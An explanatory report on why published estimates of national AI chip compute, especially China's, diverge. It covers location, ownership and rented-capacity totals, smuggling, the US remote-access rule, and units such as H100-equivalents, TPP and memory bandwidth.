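# Why estimates of national AI compute stocks diverge so widely

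## What an AI compute stock is and how far the published figures differ

A national AI compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips that a country holds, owns or can use. Governments and researchers treat it as a rough measure of how much AI a country can build and run. No agreed statistics exist. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, private firms own most American data centers, and some of the chips in China were smuggled in. Researchers therefore estimate the stock from company accounts, customs records, factory capacity and court documents. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps databases of AI chips and data centers.

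The estimates differ several-fold, most of all for China. Around the end of 2025, published central estimates for China ranged from about 1 million to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, and the top of one estimator's range was 4.8 million. The Chinese government also publishes a total, but in a different unit.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Training or running a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does many of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are all AI chips. Engineers rate them in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers a chip can do per second. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the H100 came out in 2022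 at about $34,000, and a single AI chip at full load uses around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

An AI chip is sold as one unit but contains several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's numbers and feed them to the die fast enough to keep it busy. The package is the base that holds the die and memory and wires them together. A picture in *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), shows an H100 with one large processor in the middle and six memory stacks around it, though most versions of the H100 use only five.

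TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading logic dies and assembles the finished packages, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. A country can have plenty of one part and too little of another, and logic dies are useless without memory, so an estimate of Chinese production has to cover both.

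### Stock and flow, shipped and installed

A stock is the amount that exists on a given date, and a flow is the amount added over a period. The two are easily confused for AI chips because the flow is so large. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists worldwide chip sales by quarter. Its median figures for the H100 and the H200, a later version with the same rated speed, add up to about 930,000 chips by the end of 2023. Nvidia sold another 2.7 million in 2024, which brought the stock to 3.6 million, nearly four times the total a year earlier.

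Growth has slowed since then but is still fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, equal to a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

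Estimates dated only a few months apart can differ widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. (An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a chip's rated speed divided by that of one H100.) By April the figure being cited was about 20 million. World capacity had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, or roughly a third every three months, so one more quarter of sales would be enough to explain the gap.

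Stocks also shrink as chips fail or their owners retire them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly account for this, because recent sales are much larger than older ones. At the growth rates above, the resulting error is probably small.

The gap between shipped and installed chips can be a bigger problem. A shipped chip has left its maker and been delivered, while an installed chip is powered and running in a data center. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation or use but "not necessarily already online", and chips can sit in warehouses for a long time if the local grid cannot power them. Political decisions can also delay installation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (November 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding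 approval for large-scale imports. Those chips amount to 600,000 H100e, more than a fifth of the highest central estimate of China's stock a year earlier. Nvidia has made and shipped them, but no data center on the mainland runs them. An estimator working at the end of 2026 has to decide whether to count them as Chinese compute.

Counts that start from known data centers tend instead to be too low, because they miss computing capacity that nobody has confirmed. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted large AI clusters by country and warned that their Chinese data cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

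### The published figures

Epoch AI published two different estimates of China's share of AI compute in 2026. In April, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In October, Epoch AI instead traced chips through customs records and found that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States, according to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

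Also in April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese firms could use by any route, including smuggling and renting capacity abroad. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million H100e. The same month, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced an official total of 1,882 exaflops, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflops is a billion billion operations per second.

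| Figure | Source and date of publication | Position as of | Unit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: just over 5% of the world | Epoch AI, April 2026 | End of 2025 | Share of total computing power | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought; no smuggled chips, no capacity rented abroad |
| China: about 10% of the world | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Since 2022 | Share of AI compute | Chips traced to China through customs records, plus Chinese production |
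| China: 2.8 million (90% interval 1.8–4.8 million) | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About the end of 2025 | H100e | Legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production, capacity rented abroad |
| China: 1,882 | Chinese ministry, in Xinhua Daily Telegraph, April 2026 | End of March 2026 | Exaflops, precision not given | "Intelligent computing power" nationwide |
| United States: 72% of the world | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Since 2022 | Share of AI compute | Chips traced to the United States through customs records |
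| World: about 20 million | Epoch AI's total, as ChinaTalk cites it, April 2026 | About the end of 2025 | H100e | Chips from the five largest designers |

The ownership figure is a little over 5% of 20 million H100e, or just over one million, and ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million is well over twice as large. (ChinaTalk describes its total as about an eighth of the world's compute, but it is 14% of 20 million, which is closer to a seventh.) The ownership figure is also well below the bottom of ChinaTalk's 90% interval, the range an estimator thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. The two figures measure different quantities; if they didn't, at least one would probably be badly wrong. Epoch AI deliberately leaves out smuggled chips and rented capacity, and its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) describes the database as a record of ownership, not usage.

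Epoch AI's 5% share left out smuggled compute, among other things. Three weeks later, its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly 3% of the world's stock, and adding it would raise the Chinese share from just over 5% to about 8%. At the end of April, someone citing Epoch AI could therefore have defended either share, depending on whether they counted smuggled compute as China's.

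The October share of 10% also does not show that China's portion doubled in the meantime. It is based on where chips crossed borders rather than who bought them, and its data probably extend some months later.

The official Chinese figure describes the end of March 2026, so it needs adjusting before it is compared with estimates for the end of 2025. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the ministry's total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops. A reader who commented on the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of that year. On those numbers, the official total doubled in six months and then rose another 18% in three. The doubling is surprising because official Nvidia exports to China had paused for part of 2025. The ministry may have widened its count, or operators may have switched on chips they already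 had, but the published totals alone don't show which.

Official figures can also use different boundaries from outside estimates. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from the ministry's think tank CAICT, once put the country's total computing power at 135 exaflops. That total covered general-purpose computing as well as AI, and counted only servers for the general-purpose part. It also left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so it would exclude the H200s stored in Hong Kong.

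Comparing figures in different units can produce much larger errors than these. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, compares the official total of 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The headline ratio is arithmetically correct but is poor evidence of hidden machines. The Top500 uses a more demanding kind of calculation, and the same article estimates that the official total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops by that standard, or 8 to 16 times smaller. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because China has stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines to the ranking.

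American figures are less contentious, although the US government publishes no national total. The Star cites estimates from Stanford's AI institute and others that put the US share of world capacity at 50 to 75%, and the customs-based 72% falls inside that range. The US figures are less contentious partly because the US share is so large. An error of five percentage points changes a 72% share by about a fourteenth, but it would double a 5% share or reduce it to zero. China's true total could therefore be quite uncertain without casting doubt on the US lead, but the size of that lead would still change a great deal: 72% is about seven times a Chinese share of 10% and more than fourteen times a share of 5%.

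The world total of 20 million H100e is easy to confuse with a count of physical chips. Epoch AI also reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, counting weak and strong chips equally. The match is a coincidence. Neither figure covers smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100e from these designers in its Chinese total but not in the world total it divides by, which adds about one percentage point to China's share.

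### Who uses the figures

Export-control officials need these numbers most directly, because nobody can tell how well a limit on China's compute is working without some idea of how much compute China has. ChinaTalk makes this argument and wants Washington to require cloud companies to know and report who their customers are. The enforcement debate uses the same kind of estimate. For example, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips when discussing whether regulators should verify where chips are. Forecasters use the stock and its growth to project how much computing future models will get and which countries will be able to supply it. Estimates also matter to people drafting compute thresholds, which are amounts of computing above which a rule imposes duties or restrictions. Several governments already impose requirements on models whose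 training exceeds such a threshold. Drafters need a rough idea of how much compute exists and who can use it, because a threshold that a handful of developers can reach today may catch many more within a few years.

An estimator must first decide whose compute counts, and then choose a unit. The count can start with chips sold openly, which leave traces in company accounts and customs records. The estimator then adds Chinese production, estimating logic dies and memory separately, followed by smuggled chips, and checks the total against independent evidence. The last step, which depends on the others, is to ask how much the remaining disagreement matters for the forecasts behind compute thresholds, and what new evidence would reduce it.

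## Whose compute is counted: location, ownership and rented capacity

The phrase "China's compute" can refer to three totals. A location total covers the AI chips on Chinese territory, whoever owns them. An ownership total covers the chips Chinese companies own, wherever those chips are. A use total covers the chips Chinese companies can run their work on, including chips they rent in other countries and operate over the internet (remote access).

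The same chips can count toward different countries depending on whether a total is based on location, ownership or use. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, describes a deal that gives the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. The supplier, Nscale, is a British company that rents out computing power. These chips belong in Indonesia's total by location, Britain's by ownership (assuming Nscale owns them) and China's by use.

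### What each total is good for

A location total suits questions about what a government controls. The Chinese government can inspect or requisition chips on its own soil, and those chips would keep running if foreign cloud companies dropped their Chinese customers. China's official figures are location totals, including the 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) attributes to the National Data Administration. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives later totals of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026 and more than 2,450 a month later. A 12% rise in one month is surprisingly fast, but the two figures come from different agencies, which may not count the same things.

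Researchers can also estimate how much compute is located in a country by counting its data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. It also reports that published estimates of Chinese data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Measured in gigawatts, the US lead is 2.3 to 1, compared with the 7 to 1 that Epoch AI found for AI chips using customs records. But data center capacity includes ordinary servers, and older chips do less work per watt, so a building count is weak evidence about AI compute unless we know which chips are inside.

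An ownership total is useful for studying who paid for the chips, who earns money from them and who decides which customers get access. It is also the easiest total to build from company accounts. But it can badly misrepresent who is developing AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), and virtually all of it belonged to OpenAI's cloud suppliers. A company-by-company ownership count would attribute almost no compute to OpenAI, although OpenAI was using more than all Chinese companies together had openly bought.

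An estimator needs the use total to find out which models a country's developers could train and run. It is the hardest of the three totals to measure because most rental contracts are private.

For China, counting compute by location and counting it by ownership give similar totals. Epoch AI knows of no large American cloud company running AI chips inside mainland China, so there is little foreign-owned capacity to subtract from the location count. Leasing within the country doesn't affect the totals either, since the owner and the renter are both Chinese.

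Chinese companies operate data centers abroad. *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) reports that Alibaba is expanding in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France, and plans its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands. But the US government already required a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. That document comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A Chinese company that wants thousands of the newest Nvidia chips abroad therefore has a strong reason to rent them from a foreign owner, and that is why China's use total is so much larger than the other two totals.

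### Reconciling 6%, 9% and 14%

Estimates of China's share disagree much less when they are measured against the same world total. One such total, for about the end of 2025, is 20 million H100e. It covers the five largest chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese, so a comparable Chinese total should start with legal imports and Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk puts legal imports at about 460,000 H100e and Huawei's output at about 700,000, which add up to roughly 1.2 million, or 6% of the world total. The other rows add Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's central estimate of capacity rented abroad.

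| What the total includes | Added (million H100e) | Running total (million H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips as well | 0.66 | 1.82 | 9% |
| Capacity rented abroad as well | 1.03 | 2.85 | 14% |

Epoch AI's April figure of just over 5% corresponds to the first row but is slightly lower because Epoch AI puts legal Nvidia imports at about 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's "eighth" corresponds to the last row, although its total counts fewer smuggled chips and includes the smaller Chinese designers. Both estimates describe roughly the end of 2025 and fit the same world total, so nearly all of the gap between them comes from differences in definition.

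Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of 10% comes closest to counting compute by location, and it is close to the 9% in the table. The match may be partly luck, because Epoch AI's data probably extend to a later date and customs records may miss chips that smugglers never declared.

The 6% also excludes smuggled chips, although these have owners in China too. Epoch AI now lists their buyers as a separate category of owner because it does not know how far they overlap with the official customers. Including the smuggled chips would bring the ownership total closer to 9%, so the published 5% is better read as the share that Chinese companies acquired openly.

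Even with an agreed definition, estimates for the added categories may be inaccurate. ChinaTalk estimates rented capacity at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. With the other figures held fixed, that range alone would put China's share anywhere between 12% and 18%.

### How researchers estimate rented capacity

ChinaTalk calls its figure for remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the researcher sets a plausible range for each unknown quantity, and a computer repeatedly picks a random value from every range and adds up the results. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. The simulation gave a median of 1,026,000 H100e.

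The inputs are mostly individual data centers. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, southern Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ChinaTalk added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and for data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia, which it based on tender documents and press reports. The ranges are narrow for the few sites with confirmed chip counts, such as one connected with the Chinese company INF Tech.

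ChinaTalk then scaled up the known access by a multiplier to account for access that nobody has discovered. This is the weakest part of the method, because there is little evidence for how large the multiplier should be, and any error in it carries through to the total. ChinaTalk identifies neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, as the least understood part of the market.

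Even a well-reported deal can leave the amount of compute uncertain. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, describes a five-year contract for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, but neither company has said which chips they are. If they are H100s, the deal provides 100,000 H100e. If they are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at about 2.5 H100e each, it provides 250,000. The difference is about 15% of ChinaTalk's median for all remote access.

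Seven billion dollars over five years for 100,000 chips works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing puts at 43% below standard H100 rates. The low price suggests older chips, although a customer renting that many for five years would expect a large discount anyway.

A researcher can also work from the top down, starting with all the compute that cloud companies could rent out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and attributes about 60% of Nvidia compute to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Meta is not a large cloud provider, and removing its share of roughly 12% leaves about 6.2 million H100e. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 0.85 million. Other neoclouds may own more than half of the remaining quarter of Nvidia compute, which would be around 2 million. The total is about 9 million rentable H100e.

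The next step would be to multiply by the share that Chinese customers rent, which nobody outside the industry knows. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers, and none would disclose the share. A 5% share would give 450,000 H100e, and a 20% share would give 1.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range. The top-down method therefore can't replace the count of individual sites, but it helps to check whether that count is plausible.

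ChinaTalk's median implies that Chinese companies were renting about a ninth of the 9 million. Their share of what was available to rent would have been higher, since the cloud companies keep many of these chips for their own use. The median is also about 60% of what OpenAI was using at the time, and OpenAI is almost certainly the AI developer that rents the most Nvidia compute. Those proportions are high but not absurd for a group of customers that includes ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

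A later estimate almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's median but probably doesn't confirm it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's remote access at about 1 million H100e for 2026, out of 4.6 million in all. ChinaTalk's median was for the end of 2025, and if rented capacity had since grown as fast as the world's stock, it would have passed 2 million by October. Either Chinese companies added little foreign capacity during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the reported deals, or the two estimates disagree by a factor of about two.

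It is also unclear what the rented chips can be used for. ChinaTalk argues that latency, the delay as data travels between China and a distant data center, probably rules out large-scale training. A reader who commented on the article disagreed, and thought that limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad were the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and the engineers in Beijing can tolerate a short delay. BIS evidently also thinks such training is feasible, since it wrote its new rule partly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips.

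### Chips that appear in two countries' totals

Each definition works on its own, but adding or comparing totals that use different definitions causes errors. The 6,000 chips Tencent uses in Indonesia come to about 15,000 H100e. If Indonesia reports by location, Britain by ownership and China by use, all three national totals will include these chips. They will then add about 45,000 H100e to the combined total, overstating it by about 30,000.

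Assigning each chip to only one country avoids double counting. An estimator who adds 1.03 million rented H100e to China's total has to subtract the same amount from the totals of the countries that host or own the chips. The US total is so large that it would hardly change. The effect could be largest for a host such as Malaysia, where a few clusters built for foreign tenants may account for much of the national stock.

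Comparisons between the United States and China often mix definitions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), for example, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. Under these definitions, a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents is counted twice, while a chip that an American company owns and uses in Norway is left out. There are still good reasons to make this comparison, because US-based chips are the ones Washington can most easily protect, and Chinese developers depend heavily on what they can rent.

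What counts as "use" is also unclear. At least 16 providers based outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, many of them on American chips (Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026). DeepSeek does not rent those chips or decide how they are used. Most estimators would leave them out of China's total, and ChinaTalk's list of inputs does not include them. But an estimate of the compute used to run Chinese models worldwide would need to count them.

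Epoch AI faced the same problem with American companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI followed each developer's accounting, so it counted this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and tried to exclude it for OpenAI, which does not. It estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25%. The US total stays the same because all of these companies are American. If an American cloud company ran a Chinese developer's model, the choice would change which country the compute was counted for.

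### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips abroad. In August, a US agency was already mapping how they did this, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by early November, Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota that reserved 51% for non-Chinese customers. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent more capacity before Washington acted, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

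The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In effect, BIS has extended controls based on location and ownership to cover use as well.

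The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP, the measure used in US export controls, is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, and Tencent's deal in Indonesia is roughly 20 times as large. BIS adds together data centers that share resources over a network, so operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across them.

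The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, and separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned companies are exempt from that second requirement if certain transactions are reported.

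The rule could produce the first systematic record of who rents which compute. BIS expects data centers and chip sellers to look into their customers, including indirect Chinese owners, and license applications should show where the large clusters are and who uses them. ChinaTalk lacked this information and had to use a multiplier instead. Small deals will go unrecorded, but they can't make up much of the total, because keeping a million H100e below the threshold would take more than 1,300 separate data centers.

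The record will still have gaps. Applications go to BIS, so outside researchers may see only totals or nothing. An operator that drops its Chinese customers instead of applying will not appear in the record. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance's apps rely on such systems, so part of the largest known block of rented capacity may need no license.

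The rule may also shrink the quantity researchers are trying to measure. If operators ended every Chinese rental, China's share on the end-2025 figures would drop from 14% to 9%, but totals based on location or ownership would stay the same because no chips would move or change owner. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, combined with an end to licenses for H200 exports to China, would raise the US lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If the American stock stayed the same, that would halve the compute available to Chinese companies. Any total based on compute use after February 2027 will therefore depend on how firmly BIS enforces the rule, and older estimates of rented capacity will be a poor guide to it.

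### Which chips belong in the total

After deciding whose compute to count, an estimator still has to decide which chips to include, though this usually matters less.

Smaller Chinese designers make the most difference at present. ChinaTalk counted nine of them, led by Alibaba's T-Head with about 470,000 chips. The nine had sold nearly 1.2 million chips in total, almost as many as Huawei, which had sold 1.25 million. But their chips are much weaker, at about 0.17 H100e each, so together they add only about 200,000 H100e, or about 17%, to the 1.16 million in the first row of the table. Sales figures for some of the nine stop in mid-2025, so the true addition is probably somewhat larger.

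ChinaTalk left out even smaller firms such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but have published no specifications. If their chips are about as fast as T-Head's, 10,000 of them would equal only 1,500 H100e.

Old chips matter even less. ChinaTalk makes no deduction for worn-out chips, but its count starts with Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It estimates that Chinese buyers got about 198,000 A100s, or 62,000 H100e, before the United States banned the sales in October 2022. If all of them had since failed or gone out of use, the 2.85 million total would fall by about 2%.

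The best evidence on retirement comes from CoreWeave, which publishes more about its chips than most cloud companies do. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 pre-2023 chips during 2023, a number equal to less than 2% of the roughly 500,000 chips it was running by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes no retirements in 2026 because demand for older chips is still strong.

Chips bought but not yet installed can matter much more. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chips awaiting power brought the company's holdings to 852,000, 9% more. The gap can be wider elsewhere. In its model of OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation. The world's stock has been growing by about a third every quarter, so a one-quarter delay would mean that only about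 15 million of the 20 million H100e were running.

China's share of installed chips would match its share of delivered chips if its installation delays were typical, but they may be longer. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) reports that only 13.6% of the 2026 AI projects of China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, were running by November, because the sites were waiting for grid connections. This is one company, and some projects begun during a year will always be unfinished in November. If such delays are common in China, though, its share of installed chips would be noticeably smaller than its share of delivered chips.

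Whether the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong count towards China's total depends on whether the estimate includes uninstalled chips and whether it treats Hong Kong as part of China. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a location total using that definition would include the chips, but China's own computing index would not. The chips equal more than half of everything in the table's first row.

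## The units: H100-equivalents, exaflops and memory bandwidth

Even after an estimator has decided which chips to count, the total depends on the unit. Chinese companies bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export rules. Those chips equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed. Both figures are correct, because some AI work is limited by how fast a chip does arithmetic and some by how fast it can get data from memory.

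### Arithmetic speed and precision

AI chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, called the precision. The common formats for decimal numbers are FP16 (16 bits), FP8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits). Fewer bits make the number coarser, but the chip has less data to move and needs less circuitry per calculation, so its rated speed roughly doubles each time the precision halves. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. It has no 4-bit circuits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do. Anyone who misreads the precision of a published speed can easily be wrong by a factor of two or four.

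Epoch AI normally makes the comparison at 8 bits:

H100e = dense 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

By this formula, Nvidia's GB200 is worth 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, is worth 0.66. Some chips can't calculate in FP8. For those, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead:

H100e = dense 16-bit speed ÷ 989 trillion operations per second

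Both formulas use a chip's "dense" speed. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the arithmetic if a developer has set two of every four numbers in the model to zero, which doubles the rated speed. Nvidia often advertises this doubled "sparse" speed, which is 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 8 bits. Estimators generally use dense speeds because few developers of large models use the feature.

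Dense and sparse ratings are easy to mix up. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* lists Nvidia's B200 at about 10,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits. Epoch AI's factor for the GB200, which uses the same kind of chip, implies about 5,000 trillion, so ChinaTalk's number is probably the sparse rating. An estimator who used ChinaTalk's number would count 100,000 of these chips as 505,000 H100e instead of 253,000.

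US export controls account for precision differently, by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The result, called total processing performance (TPP), is about 15,800 for an H100 at both 8 and 16 bits. For most chips, dividing TPP by 15,800 therefore gives the same answer as the H100e formulas. The US rules also use dense speeds, and if a chip's TPP varies with precision, the highest value counts.

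TPP and H100e diverge for chips that are especially fast at 4 bits. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and roughly 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP of 54,000 is 3.4 times the H100's, but at 8 bits it counts as only 2.5 H100e. For a model that works well at 4 bits, the B300 is 6.8 times as fast as the H100, which has to use its 8-bit circuits. ChinaTalk objects to 8-bit comparisons because they leave out 4-bit computation, which only newer chips support. This objection will become stronger as developers train and run more models at 4 bits.

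### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, usually measured in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, but it is much slower at arithmetic, doing only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| | H100 | H20 | Ratio | 1.5 million H20s, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
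| Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 1.8 million |

Nvidia chose this lopsided design in response to US export rules. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one tier of the October 2023 controls began. Those controls set no limit on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic performance and kept its memory fast. In April 2025 the US government began requiring an export license for the H20 and for chips that match its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips.

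Which ratio applies depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the chip processes at once. To produce a token, the chip reads the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, and the chip does two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A chip processing several tokens together can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so a larger batch means more arithmetic per byte read.

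Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The figures match a pair of H100s, though the answer is the same for one:

3,960 trillion operations ÷ 6.7 trillion bytes ÷ 2 operations per token = 295 tokens

With fewer than 295 tokens in progress, an H100's arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory. For an H20, the threshold is 37 tokens. Below 37 tokens, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is about 19% faster. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 tokens, and from 295 upward the H20 runs at 15% of the H100's speed.

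Training uses enormous batches, and so does prefill, the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the whole prompt at once. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in both. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, so the batch is only as large as the number of conversations the chip is handling. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes decode as usually memory-bound.

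Finn's threshold leaves out each conversation's stored context, which the chip must also read. Conversations generally can't share this context, so long contexts make memory more of a bottleneck. Many recent models also send each token through only a few of their parts, which leaves each part with a smaller batch. In practice, an operator may need well over 295 conversations before arithmetic limits an H100.

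The choice of unit can change which part of China's stock looks largest. ChinaTalk's April count put Huawei's 1.25 million chips at about 700,000 H100e, three times the H20s' total. Even if all of them were 910Cs, Huawei's better chip, they would have the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s, well below the H20s' 1.8 million. Huawei's chips are therefore the first to consider when estimating China's capacity to train large models, but the H20s are also important when estimating how many users it could serve.

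### Conversion factors for Huawei's chips

The Ascend 910C needs the 16-bit formula because it has no native FP8 circuits. Epoch AI's totals for Huawei's 2026 output imply about 0.79 H100e per 910C. The older 910B, which has one logic die instead of two, comes to between 0.3 and 0.4 H100e, depending on the version. The new Ascend 950 supports FP8, at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so the usual formula applies.

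| Chip | Basis | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 8-bit | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia H200 | 8-bit | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.43 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 8-bit | 2.53 | 8.0 | 2.39 |
| Ascend 910B | 16-bit | 0.3–0.4 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 0.79 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8-bit | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8-bit | 0.51 | 4.0 | 1.19 |

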